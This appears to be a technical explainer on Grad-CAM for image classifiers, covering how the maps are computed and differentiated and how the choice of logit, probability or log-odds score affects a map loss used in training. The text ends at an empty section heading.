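# Training on Grad-CAM maps: how gradient-weighted class activation maps are built, differentiated and used in a loss

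## What is a class activation map, and why train on one?

A class activation map is a coarse heatmap showing which parts of an image raise a neural network's score for one class, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Most people draw these maps after training, to inspect the classifier. Some researchers use them during training, by adding a penalty that grows when the map falls on the wrong part of the image. The optimiser then changes the network so that the map moves. These researchers usually compute the map with Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping.

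### From pixels to a score

The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, written A^k for channel k. A layer can have hundreds of channels. Between layers, a function called the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, while deeper ones respond to larger and more specific patterns, such as ears or wheels, on a coarser grid. In VGG-16, an older network that is often used in this literature, the last convolutional layers produce grids of only 14 × 14 cells.

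We can split such a network into a backbone and a head. The backbone is every layer up to the feature maps we want to look at. The head turns those maps into one raw score per class, called the logit and written y^c for class c. In ResNet, another standard network, the head averages each feature map over all positions, multiplies each average by a learned weight for the class, and adds up the products. VGG-16 has a longer head with several layers. Both heads output only the class scores, so we can't tell from a high logit for "dog" where the dog is in the photograph, or whether the score came from the dog at all.

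Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so two classes with logits of 2 and 0 get 88% and 12%. A task loss compares these probabilities with the correct label during training. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is right and 2.13 if the second is.

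The optimiser lowers the loss using the gradient of the loss, which contains a slope for every weight in the network. Each slope measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from output to input, applying the chain rule layer by layer. The optimiser then moves each weight a small step against its slope and repeats the process with the next batch of images.

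Backpropagation can also start from one logit instead of the loss. With the network's weights held fixed, it then gives the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels or the feature maps. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and many of them start from such gradients. A class activation map is an attribution at the resolution of the feature maps. It is a weighted sum of the feature maps A^k, where each weight expresses how much channel k counts towards class c. Grad-CAM gets these weights by averaging gradients of the logit.

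### The right answer from the wrong region

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, fine-tuned a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 relevant pictures for each class from a popular image search engine. Accuracy was good on validation pictures from the same search engine but only 82% at test time. The network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so hairstyle predicted the label, and the network could give the right answer from a region that has nothing to do with the profession.

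Selvaraju and colleagues fixed this problem by hand. They added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model, which reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The map's only role was to help them see which images to collect.

Maps of this kind are drawn after training, and drawing them doesn't change the network's weights. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the map either, because cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities and the labels. If two networks give identical probabilities on every training picture, one by using hairstyles and the other by using stethoscopes, their losses are identical, so the loss offers no reason to prefer the one that uses stethoscopes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wrote in *Right for the Right Reasons* that explanation tools in general "cannot correct the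 problems they reveal", and Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about class activation maps in *CAMAL*.

Even with heatmaps, people can miss what a network relies on if they don't look in the right place. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a heatmap method other than Grad-CAM on a neural network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, a 20-class photograph dataset. They inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand but missed that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the image border to make each picture square. They found this later by clustering the heatmaps automatically.

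### Putting the map into the loss

Collecting better pictures is a good remedy where better pictures exist. The alternative leaves the pictures alone and changes what training optimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second, the map loss, is computed from each image's map, for example as the share of the map's total that falls outside a marked region. The weight λ sets how much the map loss counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. When λ is above zero, two networks that agree on every probability can have different losses if their maps differ, which gives the optimiser a gradient for changing the map even when the probabilities stay the same. The map loss is used only during training, so the classifier runs the same way afterwards as one trained without it.

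The right λ depends on the scale of the map loss, so values from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) tried weights from 0.1 to 1.0 with a penalty that ranges from 0 to 1. Ross and colleagues penalised squared gradients and mostly used a weight of 1,000, because that made the two loss terms similar in size.

A toy experiment by Ross and colleagues shows that such a term can change which rule a network learns when the labels fit more than one. Their images were 5 × 5 pixels and fell into two classes, which either of two rules could separate perfectly: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. A small network trained in the ordinary way always learned the corner rule, whatever its random starting point. When they penalised the network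 for sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead, from the same images and labels. This required annotations on roughly 1,000 images, about 5% of the data, or on just 50 if every training batch included the annotated ones. The network had no convolutions and the penalty applied to gradients at the pixels, so the result is evidence for the general idea but not for Grad-CAM. The experimenters also knew both rules in advance, which is rarely possible with photographs.

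Training on a class activation map makes the map a weaker check on the network, because the optimiser adjusts the network to improve the map itself. A map drawn after ordinary training avoids this problem because it played no part in the loss. Faruqui and Dubey both train on Grad-CAM and measure with it, so they claim that their maps agree more closely with annotations, but not that the network's decisions depend on the annotated regions.

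The map loss needs a reference to compare the map with, which can come from several sources. Hundal and colleagues use segmentation masks, which trace an object pixel by pixel, for breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Masks are exact but laborious to make, although automatic segmentation tools have reduced the work. Bounding boxes take less effort. Faruqui and Dubey use 15,000 chest radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. A box around a lesion also includes healthy tissue, so they penalise only activation outside the box and do not require the map to fill it.

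A different model can also supply the region, which saves human labelling. Hundal and colleagues list three papers, from 2022 to 2026, that take their target regions from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text. They consider these regions too coarse to trust. They are not neutral, since their own method competes with those papers, but the worry is reasonable because CLIP did not learn to outline objects, and its errors become part of the training target.

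The last option needs no outside region. Mirroring a photograph of a dog should also mirror the map for "dog", and a loss can penalise the difference between the map of the altered picture and the correspondingly altered map of the original. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) counts one such method, the contrastive Grad-CAM consistency of Pillai and colleagues (2022), among the losses that act on the map itself. Consistency alone doesn't require the map to highlight the dog, so a network whose map always highlighted the grass instead would also satisfy it.

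### How the idea came together

The mathematics used to train on Grad-CAM maps is older than the maps themselves. In 1992 Drucker and LeCun trained networks with a penalty on the size of the gradient at the input, a technique called double backpropagation. Ross and colleagues credit them with showing that it can improve performance on new data. Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016). CAM takes its channel weights directly from the network's head, which works only if the head is an average followed by one linear layer. Getting such a map from VGG-16 required replacing its head and retraining, and in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues the altered network's classification error was about three percentage points higher. Grad-CAM, which appeared as a preprint in 2016 and at a conference in 2017, removed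 that requirement by taking the weights from gradients. Also in 2017, Ross and colleagues applied the gradient penalty only where an annotator had marked the input as irrelevant. Training on Grad-CAM maps combines this kind of penalty with the maps.

People still use Grad-CAM this way ten years on. Faruqui and Dubey published their chest radiograph study in October 2026. In an earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), they trained a separate classifier for each abnormality. Hundal and colleagues tested the loss on six image classifiers and on agents that learn to play a shooting game. Both teams' models include transformers, which cut the image into patches and process each patch as a vector called a token. A standard transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so the teams arrange the tokens back into a grid and treat each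 vector component as a channel.

Whether the result should still be called Grad-CAM is partly a matter of taste. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit by Wall and colleagues, describes one method that applies the gradient directly to an attention map, the table of how strongly each token weights the others, and another paper that doesn't specify which attention map it used. Two results "with Grad-CAM" on transformers may therefore come from different computations. Some researchers who have boxes prefer to keep the map out of the loss. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, for example, trains an internal gate on the boxes and uses Grad-CAM only for evaluation.

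Training on a Grad-CAM map also calls for caution because it requires second derivatives. An ordinary loss depends on the network's outputs, so first derivatives are enough to reduce it. A Grad-CAM map already contains first derivatives, because its channel weights are gradients of a logit. To change the map, the optimiser therefore needs the derivatives of those gradients with respect to the network's weights. For example, let the score be y = w·a², where a is an activation and w is a weight. The derivative of y with respect to a is 2wa. If the loss penalises that derivative, the update to w depends on how the derivative changes with w, which is 2a. In a real network, the same calculation runs through every layer of the head and involves many weights.

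Faruqui and Dubey differentiated through the full Grad-CAM calculation for the one CNN in their study. For their three transformers, they treated the channel weights as constants. The optimiser could still change the map by changing the features, but the gradient left out how those changes would affect the channel weights.

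## How does Grad-CAM turn one logit into a map?

To turn the logit for one class into a map, Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

### A weight for each channel

In the forward pass, the image goes through the backbone and the head as usual. We keep the feature maps A^k from one chosen layer and pick out a single logit y^c at the end. (Grad-CAM also works with other scores, but logits are the usual choice.)

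Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. Its channels respond to the most meaningful patterns, and the fully connected layers after it lose spatial information. As expected, localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, where each filter covers only a small patch of the image. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps could tell a cat from a dog throughout the last group of layers, but failed in earlier groups, which work on finer grids.

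The backward pass starts at the chosen logit. We set the gradient to 1 for class c and to 0 for every other class, then backpropagate as far as the chosen layer and stop. This gives one slope for every channel k and position (i, j):

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The slope is the rate at which the logit rises when that one activation rises and the others stay fixed. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so there are 100,352 slopes. Grad-CAM then averages them over the Z positions in the grid (here 196), leaving one weight per channel:

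$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive channel weight means more of the channel's pattern would raise the logit, and a negative weight means more of it would lower the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues checked this interpretation by using an existing method to name the pattern each channel responds to. For a picture of a bookshop, the channels with the highest weights responded to patterns such as books and shelves, while those with the most negative weights responded to sky, road, water and cars.

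The Grad-CAM paper describes the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the head, the layers after the feature maps. The weights approximate the head by a linear function with one slope per channel. A head with several layers and ReLUs isn't linear, so the approximation holds only near the current activations, and two photographs of a bookshop can have different channel weights.

### From channel weights to a heatmap

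The next step multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the raw map, and L^c is the Grad-CAM map. The feature maps are the same for every class, so only the channel weights make the map specific to a class. The weights carry no information about position, which comes entirely from the feature maps.

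To lay the map over the photograph, we enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells. Most plotting code also rescales the values to between 0 and 1. This makes the map easier to see but removes its overall magnitude, so the map for a class with a tiny logit can look as bright as the map for one with a large logit.

The smooth blobs in published heatmaps come mostly from interpolation. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, point out that a ResNet typically has a 7 × 7 map for a 224 × 224 image, so interpolation generates 99.9% of the values. A finer grid may help. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, modified GoogLeNet, another standard CNN, to produce a 14 × 14 map instead of a 7 × 7 one. The share of images with a wrong label or a badly placed box fell from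 60.1% to 56.4%, even though classification errors rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They had also removed several layers and added a new one, so we can't attribute the improvement to the grid alone.

### An example with two channels

Consider a network with a pooled linear head, two channels and a 2 × 2 grid. For one image, the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

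The head weights the two channels by 2 and −1 for "cat", and by 0.5 and 1 for "dog". It has no bias, a constant added to each logit. Both feature maps average 1.5, so the cat logit is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the dog logit is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.25. The network predicts "dog" because that logit is higher.

Now take the gradient of the cat logit. If we raise any one cell of A^1 by 1, the average of A^1 rises by a quarter and the logit rises by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The slope is 0.5 in all four cells, so their average is also 0.5. The same reasoning gives −0.25 for the second channel. The raw map for "cat" is therefore

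$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.25\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which gives the Grad-CAM map:

$$L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

For "dog", the channel weights are 0.125 and 0.25. The raw map has no negative values, so the ReLU leaves it alone:

$$L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.75\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

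The cat map peaks at the top left and the dog map at the bottom right, although both come from the same two feature maps.

The bottom-left cell is zero in both maps because neither channel is active there. Yet raising A^1 in that cell would raise the cat logit as much as raising it anywhere else. The map multiplies sensitivity by the existing activation, so each cell's value is closer to a contribution than to a measure of how sensitive the logit is to a change there.

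### Why this equals CAM when the head is pooled and linear

The slopes in the example were the same in every cell, and this holds for any pooled linear head. Such a head computes

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

where w_k^c is the head's weight for channel k and b^c is the bias. Each activation appears once in this formula, multiplied by w_k^c / Z, so that is its slope. Averaging Z identical slopes changes nothing, and therefore

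$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

CAM weights the feature maps by w_k^c directly. Grad-CAM's raw map is the CAM map divided by Z, so the two look identical after rescaling. Selvaraju and colleagues report exactly the same localisation errors for both methods on GoogLeNet, which has a head of this kind.

If we add up the raw map over all positions, we get

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z}A_{ij}^k = y^c - b^c$$

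Without a bias, the raw map sums to the logit. The cat map above gives 2 + 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and the dog map gives 0.5 + 0.75 + 0 + 1 = 2.25. Each cell is exactly the amount its position adds to or subtracts from the logit. A bias adds the same amount to the logit for every image and has no position on the grid. Zhou and colleagues found that the bias made little or no difference to classification, so they set it to zero.

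Papers differ on the factor of Z. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, so their CAM map sums to the logit without division. In a short version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe CAM's weights as "precisely" Grad-CAM's, but in the appendix to the full paper they derive the factor and note that rescaling removes it. The factor is harmless in a picture, but it changes the size of a map loss that uses the values without rescaling them. On a 14 × 14 grid, the Grad-CAM values are 196 times smaller than the CAM values.

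The proof requires feature maps that go straight into the pooling. If we take them from an earlier layer, or from just before a final ReLU, the slopes can differ between positions. VGG-16 doesn't meet the condition either, because its head is longer. Grad-CAM still gives a map for such a network, but the raw map may not sum to the logit, so we can't read its cells as exact shares of the score.

With a pooled linear head, we can therefore take the channel weights directly from the final layer and skip the backward pass.

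### Why Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU after summing the weighted channels, so a channel with a negative weight can lower a cell's value in the final map. In the top-right cell of the cat map, the first channel contributes 1 and the second −0.5, which leaves 0.5. If we applied the ReLU to each weighted channel separately, the −0.5 would become 0 and the cell would be 1.

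Selvaraju and colleagues add the ReLU to keep only the positions that count in favour of the class. They expect the negative positions to belong to other categories in the image. This holds in the example, where the cell that subtracts 1 from the cat logit is also the brightest cell in the dog map.

The discarded values are still part of the score. After the ReLU, the cat map sums to 2.5, although the logit is only 1.5. A person who saw only this map would not know that something at the bottom right was holding the cat logit down. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this information with what they call counterfactual explanations: they flip the sign of the gradients, compute the channel weights again and apply the ReLU as before. For "cat" this gives

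$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Removing whatever the map highlights should increase the network's confidence in the class. In this example, setting the bottom-right activation of A^2 to zero raises the cat logit from 1.5 to 2.5.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the effect of the ReLU on ImageNet's localisation task, which requires both a correct label and a box around the object. They kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. For the network's top prediction, the error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. They attribute the difference to negative values in the map, which they interpret as confusion between classes that occur together. Their main result for VGG-16 is an error of 56.51%, but they apparently cropped the images differently for the ReLU test, so the difference between its two errors matters more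 than their exact values.

That explanation may be incomplete. If a cell is above 15% of the maximum, it stays above it whether or not we set the negative cells to zero, so the ReLU alone should hardly move the box. It would matter if the code first rescaled the map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. The raw cat map would then be

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5\\0.33&0\end{bmatrix}$$

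and three cells would pass the threshold instead of two, including one where nothing is active. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore come from the rescaling.

The test is also a weak check on whether a map is specific to its class, because most ImageNet pictures contain only one class. Replacing every gradient with its absolute value reduced the error slightly, to 58.19%, but it also erased the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs partly for that reason. When they instead blocked negative gradients during the backward pass, the error rose to 83.95%. So negative gradients help to make a good map, even though Grad-CAM's final ReLU discards negative values. When a loss uses the map, that ReLU also blocks the training gradient wherever the raw map is negative.

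### What averaging gains and loses

With a pooled linear head, a channel's slope is the same at every position, so averaging the slopes loses nothing. Other heads can give the same channel a different slope at each position. For example, an ear detector might raise the "cat" score near the top of the picture and have no effect on it at the bottom. Grad-CAM loses this difference because it averages the slopes into one weight per channel. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the map can then highlight places that had no effect on the score.

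They propose multiplying each activation by its own slope and adding up the channels, with no averaging:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two grids cell by cell. If the head is a single fully connected layer, with a separate weight for every position of every channel, the logit is the sum of each activation times its weight, plus a bias. The logit's slope with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so HiResCAM's products are the same terms that the head adds up, and the map is an exact breakdown of the logit, apart from the bias.

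Take one channel and a head of this type, with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad w = \begin{bmatrix}0&2\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The logit is 2 × 2 = 4, and all of it comes from the top-right cell. HiResCAM puts 4 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 1, so its map equals A, which peaks at the top left, where the weight is zero. The map's values also add up to 6 instead of 4. A map loss that penalised the top-left cell would penalise an activation that has no effect on the logit.

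Draelos and Carin tested how much this matters in practice by training variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC. They had to remove the pooling first, because with it Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have given identical maps. They then measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. For the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, while HiResCAM's was 0 for every class. The zeros follow from the proof, not the experiment, because for these heads the reference is the HiResCAM map itself. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging the gradients changed the map for every class, but a distance of 3.03 is hard to interpret on its own.

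Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between two regions divided by their combined area, was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the map beyond the regions the network used, and that the extra area often happens to cover more of the object. If so, some of Grad-CAM's overlap with human annotations comes from the averaging rather than the classifier.

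Grad-CAM's highlighting can spread to the wrong region. In selected examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lung for the same network and scan. Because these examples were selected, we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

Jalwana and colleagues agree that a single weight per channel loses detail, but they warn against just dropping the average. They argue that gradients are so sensitive to the activations that a tiny change can greatly alter the weight of one cell and produce a misleading map. Averaging over positions dampens these changes. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average. This raised the error only slightly, from 59.65% to 59.96%, and they blamed noise for the increase. Grad-CAM++, a later variant, still uses one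 weight per channel but counts some positions more than others.

CAMERAS, a method by Jalwana and colleagues, averages over image sizes instead of positions. It runs the network on progressively larger copies of the image, up to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and skips any copy that changes the predicted class. It enlarges the activations and gradients from each run to the size of the original image, averages each of them across the runs, and multiplies the two averages cell by cell. This keeps a separate weight for each position and gives a finer map, but it requires several passes through the network.

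Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers over cell-by-cell multiplication arises because they consider different heads. If the head is one fully connected layer, the slopes of a logit are fixed weights, and a small change in the activations can't alter them. Jalwana and colleagues' worry applies to heads with several layers, where a small change can switch a ReLU on or off and make the slopes jump. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover those heads, and they say that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee there. VGG-16 has such a head, so we have to choose, without a theorem to guide us, between a smoother map that loses detail and a more detailed one that may be noisy.

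### Turning transformer tokens into a grid

With a transformer, we first have to arrange the tokens in a grid. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the pytorch_grad_cam package, shows how to do this for a Vision Transformer (ViT). The model cuts a 384 × 384 image into 144 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final decision. We drop the class token and arrange the other 144 tokens in a 12 × 12 grid in the order of their patches, with the vector components as channels. We rearrange the gradients in the same way, then apply the Grad-CAM formula as before.

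Choosing the layer takes more care than in a CNN. This type of ViT computes its logits from the class token alone, which, as Cheng (2025) notes, leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained. Their gradients are zero, so a Grad-CAM map from the final layer's output would be blank. The tutorial instead uses the output of the second-to-last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through the last block's attention. Swin, another transformer, has no class token and averages all its tokens before a linear layer. This is a pooled linear head, so Grad-CAM on the tokens just before the averaging again equals CAM up to scale.

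Transformer activations can also be negative, unlike the feature maps of a CNN, which usually come out of a ReLU. A bright cell may therefore come from a negative weight multiplied by a negative activation. The product still counts in favour of the class, but we can no longer assume that a pattern typical of the class is present there.

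## Why do different logits give different maps, and which score should a loss use?

All classes share the same feature maps, so the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" differ only in their channel weights. The weights depend on the target score, the single number from which the backward pass starts. So far this score has been one logit, but it can also be a difference of logits or a probability, and each choice can give a different map for the same image and network.

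### Evidence for "cat", or for "cat rather than dog"

Take the two-channel example again, and start the backward pass from the cat logit minus the dog logit. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the new raw map is the raw cat map minus the raw dog map:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&-1\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.75\\0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.5&-0.25\\0&-2\end{bmatrix}$$

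The top-right cell has changed sign. It adds 0.5 to the cat logit, so it appears in the cat map as evidence for a cat. But it adds 0.75 to the dog logit, so on balance it makes "cat" less likely. The whole map sums to −0.75, which is the cat logit of 1.5 minus the dog logit of 2.25.

The difference matters most when classes look alike. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. A classifier's head can have very similar weights for two such classes. With a pooled linear head, those weights are the Grad-CAM channel weights up to scale, so the maps for the two species on a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak are nearly identical.

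Finer-CAM starts the backward pass from y^c − γy^d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 by default and average the results for the three most similar classes. When d is the Grandala, the map highlights the wings. The comparison requires only the network's logit for the Grandala, not a photograph of one. In 2020, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* had already used Grad-CAM's way of weighting feature maps to build contrastive maps.

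The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. If a cell adds 1 to the cat logit and subtracts 1 from the dog logit, it contributes 2 to the difference. Subtracting the finished maps would give only 1, because the ReLU has already set the −1 in the dog map to 0.

### The same predictions can come with different logit maps

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

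In the example, add 1 to the head's weight for the second channel in both classes. The cat weights go from (2, −1) to (2, 0), and the dog weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2). Both logits rise by 1.5, and the probabilities stay at 32% for "cat" and 68% for "dog". The probabilities stay the same for every other image too, because both logits always rise by the average of A^2. But the cat map changes:

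$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0\end{bmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

If we add 4 instead of 1, the cat map becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&2.5\\0&3\end{bmatrix}$$

which peaks in the cell that counts most heavily against "cat" in the comparison with "dog". The map for the difference of logits stays the same throughout, because the added weights cancel.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding any function of the image to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, but leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged. The paper studies gradients at the pixels, but it lists Grad-CAM among the methods that rely on individual logits. Two models that make the same predictions can therefore have different logit maps.

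This gives a map loss on a single logit a way to fall without any change in the predictions. Suppose an annotator has marked only the top-left cell, and the loss penalises the cat map everywhere else. The original map has 0.5 outside the marked cell. Now subtract 1 from the second channel's weight in both classes. The cat map becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

and the penalty is zero, but the network gives every image exactly the same probabilities as before.

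Cross-entropy does not prevent this. Its slope with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class, so the slopes sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the task loss therefore never changes the sum of a channel's head weights over the classes. That sum depends on the random starting values, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) and the map loss, if there is one.

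We don't know how much training uses this route, but one published example may show it. Schöttl (2020), in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, trained a ResNet-50 with and without a loss on the true class's logit map. For one picture of a dog, both networks gave a probability of 0.999. The logits ranged from −40.7 to 20.1 without the map loss and from −4.9 to 80.8 with it. The lowest and highest logits both rose, as they would if part of the change were common to all classes. But this is a single picture, and two separately trained networks can differ for other reasons.

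In ordinary networks, however, logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of the image, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why. They interpret each logit as an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how typical the image is of that logit's class. On this view, the gradient of the cat logit shows what would make the image look more like a typical cat, which need not be what separates cats from dogs. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, by adding a training term that brings the implied estimate closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and training that made the estimate worse had the opposite effect. The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main setting. If they are right, a logit map can be informative about the class without reliably explaining the network's decision.

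### What changes if we use the probability

Write p_c for the probability that softmax gives class c. Raising y^c slightly raises p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c). Raising another logit y^j lowers p_c at the rate p_c p_j. By the chain rule, we multiply each rate by the gradient of its logit and add up the results:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

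The sum runs over all classes, including c. The gradient of the probability is therefore p_c times the gradient of class c's logit minus p_c times the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. If we add the same function to every logit, its gradient is added to both the class's own gradient and the average, so it cancels.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, carries the same calculation through to the map. Before the ReLU, the probability map is p_c times a sum of differences between the map for class c and the map for each other class, where each difference counts in proportion to the other class's probability. With only two classes this reduces to

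$$p_{\text{cat}}\,p_{\text{dog}}\,(\text{cat map} - \text{dog map})$$

In the example, the factor is 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.22, so the raw probability map for "cat" is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.33&-0.05\\0&-0.44\end{bmatrix}$$

This has the same pattern as the map for the difference of logits. Cai shows the effect on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The map from the tiger cat logit also highlights the boxer, but the map from the probability does not.

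The multiplying factor causes problems when the network is confident. In the two-class case, it is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and approaches zero as the probability approaches 1, which is called saturation. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 recognises an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not.

Rescaling the map cancels a small factor, unless the numbers are too small to compute accurately. The problem is worse when a loss uses the map without rescaling, because images the network classifies confidently then contribute almost nothing. The optimiser can also reduce a penalty on misplaced activation just by making the network more confident, which shrinks the whole map.

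Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, partly because the gradient of the correct class's probability captures the whole effect of an activation on the cross-entropy loss. Capturing that effect with logits would require the gradients of all of them. But they make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, which may work better with logits because the softmax can saturate. They also found Grad-CAM code that uses probabilities, so a map labelled "Grad-CAM" may not come from a logit.

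They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by p_c. For a single image this only rescales the map, which explains why they saw almost no difference between the probability and its logarithm in their preliminary Grad-CAM tests. Taking the logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing when the probability is near 0, but not when it is near 1.

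Cai proposes adding the logit to the log-probability. The map then doesn't vanish at saturation, because the logit's contribution remains when the log-probability's contribution vanishes. However, adding the logit also makes the map depend again on whatever is common to all the logits. Finer-CAM has a milder version of this problem, because with γ = 0.6 its subtraction removes only 60% of the common part.

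We can avoid both problems by using the log-odds of the class:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = y^c - \ln\sum_{j\neq c} e^{y^j}$$

The gradient of this score is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_{m\neq c}\frac{p_m}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The weights on the other classes sum to 1, so the part common to all classes cancels, and no factor shrinks as the network becomes confident. If the probabilities are 90% for "cat", 9% for "dog" and 1% for "fox", the score compares "cat" with a mixture of nine parts "dog" and one part "fox". With two classes, the score is the difference of the logits. The code should compute the score from the logits because 1 − p_c can round to zero.

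On these grounds, the log-odds of the true class is a sensible default for a map loss on a softmax classifier, but it does not suit every annotation. The best evidence for a Blue Grosbeak over a Grandala may be a small part of the wing. A loss that requires the map to fill the outline of the whole bird would push the network towards features the two species share. A penalty only on activation outside the outline avoids this conflict.

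### How contrastive maps do in tests

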